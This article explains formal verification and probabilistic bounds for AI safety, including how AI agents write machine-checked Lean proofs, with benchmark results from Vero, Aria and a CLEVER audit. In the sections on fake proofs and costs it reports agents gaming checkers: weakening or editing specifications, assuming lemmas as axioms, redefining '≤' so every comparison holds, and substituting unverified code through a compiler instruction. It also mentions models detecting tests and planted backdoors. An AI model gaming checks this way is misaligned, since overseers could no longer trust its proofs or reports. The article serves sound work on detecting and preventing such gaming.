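# Quantitative Verification of AI Safety Properties and the Limits of Formal Methods

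## What it means to prove or bound a safety property

Quantitative verification of AI safety is the attempt to show, by mathematical proof or by a calculated limit, that an AI system stays within stated bounds. The tools come from two older fields. Computer scientists developed formal methods, in which a programmer specifies exactly what software must do and then proves that it does so. Safety engineers developed ways to quantify the risk of failure, so that a regulator can set a limit and a manufacturer can show that a design stays under it. AI developers mostly test models on many inputs instead, which can reveal failures but cannot show that no others exist.

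In May 2026, more than 100 people from AI companies, universities, government institutes and civil society in 13 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published that July, says that techniques that bound the likelihood of certain behaviours could give assurance like that which industry standards give for jet engines and nuclear reactors. It adds that formal verification could cover the code that AI systems write, the software through which they act, and the measures that contain them. But with current models and methods, it says, nobody can use these techniques to give strong assurance about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

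The 2025 edition has nearly the same passage, but the newer edition is more cautious where the wording differs. The 2025 edition refers to "quantitative risk bounds", while the newer one refers to bounds on the likelihood of "certain behaviors", a weaker claim because risk also depends on how much harm a behaviour does. In 2025, proofs were to show that code and containment "meet precise specifications"; now they are to show "specific safety-related properties". The hoped-for techniques were "sound and practically useful" and are now "practical". The newer edition adds that current methods are neither common nor practical for frontier systems. It also drops a sentence that credited formal verification with a "100% guarantee given specified assumptions". This is a small loss, because the sentence was correct and it mentioned the assumptions, where most of the difficulty lies.

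The passage does not contain a failure rate for an engine or a model in either edition. The comparison with reactors also predates both editions. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) describes how the nuclear industry calculates risk from design choices and how regulators set thresholds for that risk. It adds that it was not yet clear how anyone could obtain such guarantees for general-purpose AI.

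### What a proof needs

Suppose a company sets an AI agent to tidy one folder on a computer and wants to be sure that it reads nothing else. "The agent reads no file outside this folder" is a *safety property*, a statement about a system's behaviour that must hold. A *specification* states such a property, or a required function, in a formal language that a program can check. The author of the specification has to settle questions that the English sentence leaves open, such as whether a document stored elsewhere counts as inside the folder if the folder holds a shortcut to it.

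*Formal verification* means proving, by machine-checked mathematics, that a system meets its specification. The proof is about a mathematical description of the system and holds for every case that description covers. A *proof checker* is the program that accepts or rejects the proof. It can be small because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. In *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, a 1969 paper that much later work on program proofs builds on, Hoare observed that whether a line is an instance of his basic axiom depends only on its form, so it can be checked by pattern matching. The proof's author therefore doesn't need to be trusted, because a wrong step fails whether a mathematician or an AI model wrote it.

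The *trusted base* of a proof is everything the proof assumes to be correct without proving it: the specification, the checker, the compiler, the runtime, and the hardware. Hoare had already listed the compiler and the hardware. He hoped that people would one day prove those correct too, so that only "the reliability of the electronics" would limit confidence in a program.

An AI model by itself only produces text or other output. *Scaffolding* is the ordinary software around it that turns those outputs into actions and feeds the results back: the model writes a request to open a file, and the scaffolding opens the file and returns its contents. The *action boundary* is the interface in the scaffolding through which every outside effect of the agent ought to pass. *Containment* covers all the measures that limit what the system can reach, from the action boundary down to the operating system,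 the network and the hardware. (Some writers use the word more narrowly. In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016), it covers only measures that keep an AI from gaining a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly, enough power to dominate everyone else.)

### One line of code

Let b be the money left in an agent's budget and a the price of the next purchase. Before paying, the scaffolding checks that b ≥ a ≥ 0. It then runs b := b − a, which subtracts the price from the budget. The budget must never drop below zero, so the property to prove is that b ≥ 0 after this step. Hoare's method works backwards from that property.

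1. If b − a ≥ 0 before the step, then b ≥ 0 after it. This is his rule for assignment: whatever must be true of the new b must already be true of the expression b − a.
2. If b ≥ a ≥ 0, then b − a ≥ 0. This is arithmetic: subtract a from both sides of b ≥ a.
3. So if b ≥ a ≥ 0 before the step, then b ≥ 0 after it.

The proof covers every pair of numbers that passes the check. On a machine with 32-bit integers, which go up to 2,147,483,647, there are about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ such pairs, and a computer that tried a billion of them a second would need 73 years. Suppose someone had slipped in a line that sets b to −1 for one particular pair. A thousand random tests would hit that pair with a probability of about 4 in 10¹⁶. But no correct proof of the altered program could exist, so any attempt to complete one would fail, which would reveal a problem. A similar risk exists for AI. Dalrymple, Skalse and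 colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that someone could plant a backdoor in a model that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger.

However, the proof never uses the premise a ≥ 0. The premise b ≥ a is enough for ordinary integers, but not for a machine's fixed-size integers. Suppose b = 2,147,483,647, the largest value of a 32-bit signed integer, and a = −1. Then b − a is too large by one, and in a language such as Java it wraps round to −2,147,483,648, so a purchase with a negative price would leave a negative budget. The premise a ≥ 0 prevents this, because b − a then lies between 0 and b, and b already fits in the integer type. The conclusion therefore holds on the machine too, but a proof about the machine must include this step.

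Hoare lists three things that a computer might do when a result is too large: never complete the operation, return the largest number it has, or start again from zero. A proof that relies on one of these holds only on machines that behave that way. Stanford's *Hoare Logic* points out that results below zero raise the same question. For example, 1 − 2 gives 3 on a toy machine that wraps round and has only the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3. If a program on this machine subtracts spending a from a budget b without checking that b ≥ a, the specification b ≥ 0 still holds because the machine has no negative numbers, but overspending increases the budget.

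Good programmers have made this kind of mistake in real code. Jon Bentley's textbook *Programming Pearls* contained a binary search, the standard way of finding an entry in a sorted list by repeated halving, which Bentley had both proved correct and tested. Bloch (2006) reported in *Extra, Extra* that a bug in it had been found after two decades. The program computes the midpoint as (low + high) / 2, and on lists of about a billion entries or more the sum can overflow. The proof missed this because it assumed integers of unlimited size. Bloch's own version, in Java's standard library, had the same bug for about nine years. One of his fixes computes low + (high − low) / 2 instead. Here high − low is the same kind of subtraction as the budget step, and 0 ≤ low ≤ high ensures that the result fits. A tool that models 32-bit integers accurately can find the overflow. SBV, a theorem-proving library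 for the programming language Haskell, includes this midpoint calculation as an example and reports the error.

Hoare's rules also don't establish whether a program finishes, only what holds if it does. If the budget step is in a loop that repeats as long as b ≥ a, and a is 0, every pass meets the specification, but b never changes and the loop runs forever.

### Why a language model is a different kind of object

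A language model maps a prompt to a probability distribution over texts, whereas an ordinary program without deliberate randomness maps an input to a single output. At each step the network computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and the software around it draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) sets out to verify this distribution. In the usual design no token gets a probability of exactly zero, so "the model never writes this sentence" is strictly false for almost any sentence, and it is more useful to ask how often the model writes it. A harmful reply with a probability of one in 100,000 has about a 1% chance of appearing in a thousand trials, but a service that answered the same prompt ten million times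 would produce it about a hundred times.

A developer can remove the randomness by always taking the most probable token, which leaves one output per prompt, but the specification is still missing. *Better AI through Logical Scaffolding* (2019) contrasts traditional software, where the engineer specifies in a programming language which outputs belong to which inputs, with learned programs, where the engineer supplies a training dataset and the program has to match its statistics. For tasks such as vision, writing a formal specification isn't feasible. Wadhwa and colleagues concede that harmfulness has no complete formal specification either.

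The network also has nothing quite like the line b := b − a, a program step whose meaning a proof can use. It multiplies and adds in the same way whether a reply is harmless or harmful, and only the numbers differ. Code, scaffolding and containment are ordinary software, which is presumably why the Singapore contributors name them, and not the model, as candidates for formal proof.

### Three forms of guarantee

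The budget proof is a guarantee for every input and involves no probabilities, so an adversary gains nothing by picking the worst possible a and b. The claim fails only if an assumption fails, for example because another part of the program calls the step without the check, or because a second process changes a between the check and the subtraction. (Hoare listed parallel execution among the things his rules left out.) If an input satisfied every assumption and still drove b below zero, the logic or the checker would be wrong.

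A *sound bound* on a probability is a computed limit that the true value cannot cross if the stated assumptions hold. One of those assumptions must be a distribution, which specifies what varies and how. Wadhwa and colleagues fix a single prompt and let the model's replies vary. Their program, BEAVER, explores the possible replies starting with the most probable, and uses an *oracle*, a fixed test that each complete reply either passes or fails. Suppose the replies found to pass so far account for 90% of the probability, those found to fail for 3%, and the unexplored remainder for 7%. The chance of a failing reply is then between 3% and 10%, and this range does not depend on random sampling.

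That bound is calculated from the model's raw probabilities, so it no longer applies if the service samples at a different temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more or less likely. It also applies to only one prompt and doesn't cover the same request with a word changed. If the oracle passes harmful replies, the bound still holds for the oracle's judgments, but it is not a bound on harm.

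Other sound bounds hold only if failures are independent. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of two redundant components that each fail at most once in n uses. If their failures are independent, both fail together at most once in n² uses. Under the same assumption, two filters that each miss one harmful request in a thousand would both miss the same request one time in a million. But if both filters learned from the same data and miss the same requests, the joint rate could be as high as one in a thousand, and multiplying the individual rates would not reveal this.

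A *confidence bound* is calculated from samples by a method that gives a false bound at most a stated share of the time, often 5%. Unlike a sound bound, it can be false by chance even when every assumption holds. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that drives a million miles without needing its test driver, from which one may conclude that its failure rate is "probably" below one in a million miles. The "probably" matters, because a car with exactly that failure rate would still complete a million miles without a failure about 37% of the time. The larger danger is that road conditions differ from test conditions. The same paper notes that human drivers may grow more aggressive around autonomous cars once they are used to them, and the test miles would then no longer reflect current traffic. An AI model poses a further problem, because it might detect that it is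 being tested and behave differently.

Dalrymple and colleagues also allow a looser kind of guarantee, an estimate of an upper bound that converges with more computation. However, convergence in the limit gives no error margin for the amount of computation actually done.

Researchers can combine these forms, so the reader has to track which one supports each part of a result. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled adversarial system prompts (instructions placed ahead of a user's request, designed to provoke bad replies) and ran BEAVER on each. They call a prompt risky when the chance of a reply that passes the oracle falls below a set threshold. They report with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the adversarial prompts in their distribution are risky, for every task and all five models they tried. BEAVER's bound for each sampled prompt is sound, but the 42% is a confidence bound that covers only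 the kind of prompts they sampled, and an attacker can write other kinds.

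## Proving that AI-written code is correct

Programmers now hand much of their work to coding agents, AI models that can edit files and run programs, and they mostly check the results with tests and by reading them. Proof was rarely an alternative, because a machine-checked proof took an expert far longer to write than the program did. If an agent can write the proof as well as the code, the main job left for a person is to specify what the code must do. The work then goes like this:

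1. A person writes the specification and puts it where the agent cannot change it.
2. The agent writes the code and a proof that the code meets the specification.
3. The proof checker goes through the proof. At the first step that doesn't follow, it stops and reports the line, the error and the statement that still needs a proof.
4. The agent revises the proof, or the code, and submits again.
5. Once every step follows and nothing remains to prove, the checker accepts.

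Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, give a small example of a checker rejecting a proof. The task is to prove that if P and Q both hold, then Q and P both hold. The agent's last step uses the fact P where the goal is Q. The checker reports that step and the open goal Q, so the agent can locate the error. Spiwack (2026), in *Are we formal proofs yet?*, describes agents guessing an entire proof before running the checker. The first guess is almost always far off, and the agent then revises it until it passes. This wastes effort, but it doesn't make the accepted proof any less reliable.

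People have to trust the proof checker, but not the agent. In Lean, the programming language and proof assistant used in most of the studies below, a small component called the kernel checks proofs. According to slides by Lean's developers, other programmers have written independent kernels, and running the same proof through several of them can expose a bug that a single kernel would miss.

A checker confirms only that the theorem in the file has a proof. Kan and colleagues point out that an agent able to edit the file could delete or weaken the theorem it was supposed to prove, and the file would still pass. The agent therefore must not be able to edit the specification.

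### A bank account in Lean

Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Vero*, use a toy bank to show what a specification looks like. The function createAccount takes an account number and a ledger and returns a new ledger. The function accountExists returns true or false, and getBalance returns either a balance or nothing, if there is no such account. "A new account has balance zero" then becomes:

*For every id and every ledger, if accountExists(id, ledger) = false, then getBalance(id, createAccount(id, ledger)) = some 0.*

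Here "some 0" means that the account has a balance and the balance is zero. The premise limits the claim to new accounts, since an existing one may have money in it.

Suppose the ledger is a list of account numbers with their balances, and getBalance searches it from the front. If createAccount puts the new entry at the front, the proof is immediate, because the search finds the entry (id, 0) at once. If createAccount puts it at the end, the search must first get past every older entry, and the proof needs induction on the length of the ledger:

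1. If the ledger is empty, the new entry is the only one, so the search returns 0.
2. If the ledger starts with some other entry, that entry belongs to a different account, because the premise says that id isn't in the ledger. The search moves on to the rest of the ledger, which is shorter and doesn't contain id either. The claim already holds for shorter ledgers, so the search returns 0.

Two correct versions of a program can differ in how easy they are to prove correct. An agent that writes both the code and the proof can pick the version that is easier to prove.

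This specification also permits faulty bank software, such as a `createAccount` function that deletes everyone else's account. An `accountExists` function that always returns true would satisfy it too, because the premise would then never hold. In a realistic project, each function usually needs several specifications that constrain one another.

### Solvers and proof assistants

In Dafny or Verus (a verifier for Rust programs), the programmer writes the code, the specification and hints, such as a statement that stays true on every pass through a loop. The tool turns these into logical formulas and sends them to an automatic solver, which tries to prove or disprove them. In a proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq), the author writes the proof as a series of commands, and the kernel checks the resulting proof.

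A solver saves a lot of work when it succeeds. But Lean's developers, who are promoting a rival tool, say that solver-based proofs of whole programs were too brittle because small edits to the code broke them. They also describe Dafny's trusted base as "vast", and a user of a solver does normally have to trust two large programs, the solver and the translator that turns code into formulas. Proof assistants can also express any property that mathematics can, whereas Spiwack notes that fully automated methods are limited in what they can prove. The two approaches are now converging to some extent. Lean's grind command searches much as a solver does but produces an ordinary proof for the kernel to check.

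Language models used to do much better with a solver's help. In September 2025, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues published *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, which contains 12,504 formal specifications. For each one, a model must write code and a proof that the code meets the specification. Off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, though the comparison is rough because the tasks differed between languages.

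For small functions, the Lean figure is now out of date. Yao, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification*, tested a system called CoCo-Prover on two sets of Lean problems. With the model GPT-5.6 Terra, it proved all 161 problems in CLEVER and all 189 in Verina. Its task was easier than that of the 2025 models, because it received finished code and only had to write the proofs.

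### From functions to repositories

Real software consists of many functions in many files that depend on one another. Ye and colleagues built Vero, published in August 2026, to test agents on such software. They translated parts of 43 real repositories into Lean, 30 of them from Python and 13 from Dafny, Verus or Coq. The repositories include RSA encryption, a JSON library and a smart contract for deposits. People reviewed every translated definition and specification. Vero contains 743 functions for agents to write and 2,705 specifications for them to prove. Nobody had published Lean proofs of these specifications, so no model could have memorised one.

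Each agent had 90 minutes per repository and could run Lean on its drafts. In one mode it wrote both code and proofs, and in the other it received reference code and wrote only the proofs. A repository counted as solved only if the agent proved every specification, because the code might violate an unproved one.

| Agent | Repositories solved, code and proof | Specifications proved, code and proof | Repositories solved, proof only |
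|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 27 of 43 | 87.3% | 25 of 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 59.5% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5, medium effort | 2 | 65.0% | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 | 47.0% | 2 |

The best agent proved 87.3% of the specifications but finished only 63% of the repositories. Even 63% is surprisingly high if failures are independent. An average repository has 63 specifications, and if each proof had an independent 87.3% chance of success, an agent would finish a repository of that size about once in 5,000 tries. The failures are instead concentrated in a few repositories. Four repositories account for 224 of the 343 specifications that GPT-5.5 left without an accepted proof. One of them, a library that constructs the real numbers, has 82 specifications, and no agent proved any of them.

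The time limit explains some of the gap between agents. Claude Opus 4.8 was still writing proofs when its 90 minutes ran out, so its score probably understates its ability. GPT-5.5 had completed 25 of its 27 repositories after 45 minutes, and a longer run might not have added many.

### Why the last proofs are hard

One of the unsolved repositories is a smart contract for a piggy bank, with 23 specifications. All eight runs (four agents in two modes) proved the same 17 and failed on the same six. Each of the 17 is about a single call to the contract, such as that only the owner can smash the piggy bank. An agent can prove such a statement by working through the cases in one function. The other six cover every state the blockchain can reach through any sequence of calls. One of them is that, when no payments are pending, the contract's recorded balance equals the balance the blockchain holds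 for it.

To prove something about every reachable state, the agent needs an *invariant*, a statement that is true at the start and that every call preserves. The specification itself is often too weak to be an invariant, because knowing that it held before a call isn't enough to show that it holds afterwards. In that case, the agent has to find a stronger statement that is an invariant and implies the specification.

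GPT-5.5 managed this in the deposit contract. One specification requires that adding a batch of deposits have the same effect as adding them one at a time. Induction on the size of the batch fails at first, because the inductive step also depends on the contract still being in a valid state and its settings being unchanged. The agent combined five facts into one claim and proved them together. Its proofs for the whole contract took 6,052 lines and included 99 helper theorems, or lemmas, for 79 specifications.

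Lemmas often rest on other lemmas, and most agents fail more often when these chains are long. Ye and colleagues measured the length of the lemma chain behind each specification in GPT-5.5's complete proofs, then checked how the other runs had done on the same specifications. When the agents wrote both code and proof, they proved 83.9% of the specifications that needed no lemma, but only 50.6% of those with a chain of four or more. In nearly every repository that an agent finished, several specifications shared lemmas. An agent that works on each specification separately has to rediscover the same facts each time.

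Agents can sometimes avoid a hard proof by writing different code. One repository assigns workers to jobs at the lowest total cost. The reference code uses the Hungarian algorithm, which is fast, but proving that its answer is optimal requires a complicated invariant. Given this code, every agent proved 12 of the 19 specifications. When they could write their own code, three of the four agents wrote a program that tries every possible assignment and keeps the one with the lowest total cost, and they proved all 19. That program is correct, and the specifications included no speed requirement, but with 20 workers and 20 jobs it would have to go through about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ assignments.

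### Keeping fake proofs out

An agent trying to get a proof accepted may satisfy the checker without proving anything useful. Among other defences, Vero's grader takes a fresh copy of the repository and adds only the parts the agent was allowed to write, which discards any changes the agent made to a specification.

It then lists the axioms that each proof depends on and accepts only Lean's three standard ones. This check is needed because a Lean file still compiles when its author writes "sorry" in place of a missing proof or declares the desired conclusion as an axiom. The check also rejects a legitimate shortcut, which establishes a claim by running compiled code instead of giving the kernel a proof. GPT-5.5 used that shortcut for 28 specifications in a library that encodes data with 58 characters. In the example that Ye and colleagues print, the claim was true, but accepting the proof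 would have meant trusting the compiler as well as the kernel.

An agent can also cheat without suspicious axioms. For example, it can define "≤" on decimal numbers so that every comparison is true, and any specification written with "≤" then holds whatever the code does. The grader checks for such definitions and leaves doubtful cases to a language model, so this part of the grading could be wrong, even though the kernel's check should not be.

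While Ye and colleagues were developing the benchmark, one agent had to write a function that finds the shortest path through a network. It defined the function as "the length of the shortest path", which restated the specification, and then instructed the compiler to use an ordinary path-finding algorithm instead. The proofs were valid for the definition but did not cover the code that would run. The program gave the same answers as the reference on 20,440 test networks, so testing would not have revealed the substitution. The grader now forbids that compiler instruction in the agent's code.

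Specifications can also be wrong, and agents can help find the errors. Ye and colleagues let agents submit proofs that a specification was impossible to meet or that the reference code violated it, which led to the repair of 38 specifications before the final evaluation. One pair of specifications conflicted because the first required a decoder to recognise "=" as padding, while the second required it to reject every character between "9" and "A" in the standard ordering, which includes "=".

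### When experts have already chosen the lemmas

Kan and colleagues had an AI agent prove lemmas that people had already chosen. The lemmas came from Iris, a Rocq library for reasoning about programs whose threads run at the same time and share memory. Proving one can take an expert hours or even days. The researchers removed the proofs of all 4,257 lemmas in the library's four core modules, kept the statements, and had Claude Opus 4.7 write new proofs. Their system, Aria, cut the agent off from the internet and the library's version history, and allowed 30 retries per lemma. The agent proved every lemma, 79.2% of them on the first attempt, and none took more than 28 retries.

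Aria also proved 217 lemmas about parts of Rust's standard library, including its locks and shared pointers. In a library on regular languages, it proved all 318 lemmas, while earlier systems had proved about one in eight.

The original Iris proofs are public, so the model may have seen them in training. Kan and colleagues reply that, apart from trivial one-line cases, Aria's proofs differ from the originals. That rules out word-for-word copying, but a model could still reuse the idea of a proof from its training data and write it out differently. Their better evidence is that Aria proved 72 lemmas from an unfinished Lean version of Iris. No Lean proofs of these lemmas existed, but Rocq proofs of the same mathematics were available.

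Aria's perfect score and Vero's 27 out of 43 are compatible. The experts who built Iris had already decided which lemmas to state and in what order, so each proof could build on the ones before it. In Vero, the agents had to work out most of that structure themselves and, in the harder mode, write the code as well. They also had much less time. Aria's slowest Iris lemma took over 4.7 hours, about three times what Vero allowed for a whole repository.

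Yao and colleagues' CoCo-Prover provides further evidence that structure matters. It keeps a graph of which lemmas depend on which, proposes lemmas that several proofs can share, and decides how much computation to use on each goal. With Gemini 3.5 Flash it solved 26 of Vero's 43 repositories in proof-only mode, whereas an ordinary coding agent with the same model solved three. With GPT-5.6 Terra the numbers were 23 and one. Both models are newer than GPT-5.5, but the 26 isn't directly comparable with GPT-5.5's 25 because the two studies set different limits. Without the part that proposes lemmas, CoCo-Prover solved 27 of a sample of 30 small problems instead of all 30, and the cost rose by 42%.

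### The old program as the specification

Sometimes a slow but trusted program can serve as the specification. An agent can then write a faster program and prove that both give the same result for every input. Ye, Ghai and colleagues tried this with GPT-5.6 Sol in *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (October 2026). The agent found a faster version, with a proof of equality, for 156 of the 189 reference programs in Verina. The median speed-up was 12%, but a few were much larger. One program looked for the longest increasing sequence in a list of length n by trying up to 2ⁿ combinations. The agent replaced it with a program that fills in a table with one entry for each element of the list. The work now grows in proportion to n², and the new program runs more than 4,000 times faster.

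This could also repair the job-assignment program from Vero. An agent would first prove the slow version correct, then prove that a fast version is equivalent to it.

Few larger applications exist in Lean, so the researchers had agents translate programs from C, C++, Go and Rust, and then optimised 17 of the translations. The agents produced 92 faster functions with proofs. These sped up 47 of 51 test scenarios, and the average speedup across all 51 was 12%. But the optimised Lean programs were still about seven times slower than the originals, and only three scenarios ran faster than in the original language.

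The proof also covers only the second of two steps, showing that the optimised Lean program equals the translated Lean program. Only tests check the first step, which translates the original program into Lean. Across 40 translated repositories, the translations passed 87.7% of the hidden tests that the originals passed. A program proved equal to the old one also keeps all of its behaviour, including its bugs.

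### What a proof costs

Running GPT-5.5 at its highest effort on all 43 Vero repositories cost $2,865 in the code-and-proof mode, or $67 per attempt, $106 per solved repository and $1.21 per proved specification. The totals are approximate because Ye, Lou and colleagues had to estimate the cost of about two thirds of all runs. Claude Sonnet 5 cost less per proved specification, at $0.50, but more per solved repository, at $317, because it mostly proved the easy parts. Small functions cost little to prove. Yao and colleagues paid about $1.30 per problem to prove all of Verina with GPT-5.6 Terra, and about $0.42 with DeepSeek V4 Flash. But DeepSeek V4 Flash solved only 14% of Vero's repositories.

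Aria's run on Iris took 380 hours of model time, or a little over five minutes per lemma. Kan and colleagues used a flat-rate subscription and do not report what the run cost.

Spiwack, who wrote his doctorate on program proofs, set out to build a small SAT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be true. He would write the specifications, and an agent would write nearly everything else in Rocq. He usually used up a week's allowance of tokens in less than two days, and he guesses that the proofs cost about 100 times as much as the code. The experiment produced a proof file of more than 7,000 lines that he doesn't understand. He found the process much faster than writing the program and its proof by hand, but he thinks writing the program by hand without a proof would have been faster still.

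Much of his own time went into specifications and review. The main invariant was about 50 lines long, and he got it wrong at first. The agent sometimes changed his specifications, assumed lemmas as axioms, or made a function slower to simplify proofs about it. Once it duplicated his entire program to avoid proving that a change was harmless. He recommends keeping the important statements in a separate place, where a reviewer will notice any change to them. This is one small project, but it is consistent with Vero, where people spent between several hours and a few days preparing each repository, mostly choosing the source, reviewing definitions and specifications, and checking that everything built.

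AI's time savings are clearer for work that needed a proof anyway. Lean's developers report that the computer scientist Ilya Sergey, with help from Claude, verified the borrow checker of Move, a language for smart contracts, in 27 working days. The estimate without AI was five to six months. Claude handled repairs and routine cases, but Sergey had to supply the new proof strategies.

Some researchers also want to automate the specifications. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) reports a workflow in which agents study a codebase, write specifications for it and prove theorems, with almost no human labour. On three codebases, it produced over 1,200 theorems and found real bugs in a drone autopilot. Finding the bugs is useful no matter who wrote the specifications, but the number of theorems is harder to interpret because an agent can prove any number of true statements that nobody needs.

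### Software that remains hard

Concurrent software runs several threads at once, and a proof must cover every order in which their steps can happen. Two threads with ten steps each allow 184,756 orders. Vero contains almost no concurrent protocols, because they were difficult to translate into Lean projects of moderate size, and Ye, Ghai and colleagues left concurrency out of their study. Aria's results suggest that agents can write this kind of proof when experts have supplied the theory and the lemmas, but they don't show that an agent could find the lemmas for a new concurrent program itself.

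*Legacy software* is mostly written in languages that proof assistants can't handle directly, so someone has to translate the code or build a mathematical model of its language. The prospects are best for Rust. A tool called Aeneas translates a large part of Rust into Lean, and according to Lean's developers, Microsoft uses it to verify cryptographic code without changing what its engineers wrote. But Microsoft first had to rewrite that library in Rust. For an old C program, the choice is usually between a translation checked only by testing and a much more laborious proof about the C code itself.

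*Interactive software* reads files, waits for users and calls other services, and Lean has no definition of how any of these will behave. A programmer can model the outside world as a series of responses and treat the program as a function from the responses it receives to the requests it sends. A proof then covers every response the model includes. Sometimes there is no clear property to prove. Spiwack's SAT solver had a simple specification, but he found that its parser and command-line interface didn't really have one. The scaffolding around an AI agent tends to combine all of these difficulties, since it calls outside services, may run several tools at once, and often consists of Python code written without proofs in mind.

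## Errors that a correct proof does not exclude

A program can have a correct proof and still fail. The specification may require the wrong behavior or be too weak. The part that fails may have no specification, or something in the trusted base, such as the compiler or the proof checker, may be faulty. A more careful proof of the same theorem wouldn't help in any of these cases.

### Specifications that ask for too little

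A routine meant to sort a list of numbers might have the specification "the output is in ascending order". A routine that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because an empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order. Requiring every number in the output to occur in the input does not rule this routine out. Also requiring every number in the input to occur in the output does, but a routine could still drop duplicates, returning 1, 2 for the input 2, 2, 1. The specification allows only one output for each input if it also requires each number to occur equally often in both lists.

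*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) gives exact definitions. Let A(x) be the set of outputs that a specification allows for an input x that meets its premises. The specification is *strong* if A(x) has exactly one member for every such x, *weak* if A(x) has more than one member for some x, and *infeasible* if A(x) is empty for some x. The last sorting specification becomes infeasible if its author writes "strictly ascending", because no strictly ascending list contains the number 2 twice. A specification is *vacuous* if no input meets its premises. An author who wants to exclude empty lists but types "length < 0" instead of "length > 0" has written a specification that every program satisfies.

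An infeasible specification tends to reveal itself, because nobody can complete the proof. A weak or vacuous one makes the proof easier.

A specification can be weak on purpose. A route planner's specification may allow any of several equally short routes, and "the agent reads no file outside this folder" deliberately leaves nearly everything else open. A specification is at fault only if it allows something its author would reject.

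Experts make this mistake too. In a 2017 study recounted in *MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025), Fonseca and colleagues found 16 faults in three formally verified distributed systems, which are programs that run across several machines. Some of these faults came from incorrect or incomplete specifications. In such systems, a client that gets no answer resends its request, and the servers have to recognise the repeat or they might, say, make the same payment twice. The code of one of the three systems, IronFleet, did recognise repeats, but its specification didn't require this. Fonseca's team switched the feature off with a small patch, and the program still passed verification.

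### An audit of 161 specifications

*CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) adapts 161 exercises from HumanEval, a set of Python problems, to Lean. Each exercise has an English description and a human-written reference specification. An agent first writes its own specification from the description and proves it equivalent to the reference. Then it writes the code and proves that the code meets the reference. No system completed more than one of the 161 exercises in the original evaluation, which had a ten-minute limit.

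In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) ran three newer agents on all 161 problems. When an agent couldn't prove two specifications equivalent, it had to report whether it had simply failed, whether one of them was wrong, or whether both were defensible readings of the English. It also had to support any complaint with an argument, which was usually a counterexample.

The audit found 80 of the 161 reference specifications arguably wrong. The CLEVER team reviewed the findings one by one and accepted all of them. In 13 more problems, both the reference and the agents' different readings were defensible. Four problems had defects in parts that the agents weren't allowed to change. One of these requires a program whose correctness proof would essentially have to prove the Collatz conjecture, an open problem.

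These verdicts come from Claude's runs, and the researchers inspected them. As a check, the other two agents between them flagged 77 of the 81 problems with a flawed reference or helper function, and raised eight false alarms on the other 80. The researchers also tried GPT-5.1, whose training data predates CLEVER, on a sample of 16 problems. It flagged seven of the nine flawed references and none of the others, so the findings don't depend on models having seen the benchmark.

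In 21 cases the reference misstates the task. One shifts the letters of a cipher in the wrong direction and so describes decryption instead of encryption. Another requires the smallest prime instead of the largest. In 48 of the 80 references, the author made mistakes in writing the logic in Lean. The most common is an "and" where the author needed an "if". Suppose the author means "if p is positive, the result is the remainder after division by p" but writes "p is positive and the result is the remainder". For p = 0 this is false whatever the program returns, so no program can satisfy it. In 12 other references the author left out parentheses, and Lean grouped the conditions in an unintended way. One of those should require a program to swap upper and lower case, but a program that returns its input unchanged satisfies it.

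On sound problems the agents did well:

| Agent | Code proved against a sound reference (of 78) | Own valid specification, code and proof (of 157) | Code proved against a flawed reference or helper (of 81) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 | 70 (89.7%) | 151 (96.2%) | 34 |
| Codex CLI with GPT-5.4 | 72 (92.3%) | 142 (90.4%) | 33 |
| OpenHands with Kimi K2.5 | 53 (67.9%) | 118 (75.2%) | 24 |

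The best agent solved only 59 of the 161 problems under CLEVER's own scoring, which requires a match with the reference. Flaws in the benchmark account for most of the shortfall.

The last column matters more for safety. About a third of Claude's accepted proofs against the references, 34 of 104, show that a program meets a flawed specification. Claude produced such proofs for 13 of the 17 problems where the type of error suggests that the specification was too weak, but for only 21 of the other 64 flawed problems. Trying to prove the code correct therefore usually fails to reveal that a specification is too weak, though it often reveals that one is impossible to meet.

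Yao and colleagues' CoCo-Prover presumably achieved its perfect score on a repaired version of CLEVER, since no program can meet some of the reference specifications in the audited version. Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues (*WybeCoder*, 2026) also had to fix unsatisfiable specifications when they translated CLEVER for their own system.

### A verified library under attack

The compression library lean-zip shows what can go wrong outside the specification. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, de Moura (2026) describes how his colleague Kim Morrison had Claude convert zlib, a widely used C compression library, to Lean. Claude ran the Lean version on zlib's existing tests and then proved theorems about it. The main theorem is that compressing any data smaller than one gigabyte, at any compression level, and then decompressing it returns the original data. The size limit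 only made the proof easier, and de Moura thinks a human engineer would probably have removed it.

Even this theorem is weak on its own. A compressor and decompressor that both return their input unchanged would satisfy it. It also applies only to data that the library itself compressed, whereas an attacker can send anything. The library also has other theorems, for example about the compression format.

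In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes tested lean-zip by *fuzzing*, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs to find one that makes it fail. He gave the job to a Claude agent after removing all theorems and documentation, so that evidence of verification wouldn't lead the agent to give up. Sixteen fuzzers ran the code about 105 million times over about 19 hours. The agent also wrote 48 files modelled on known attacks on zlib.

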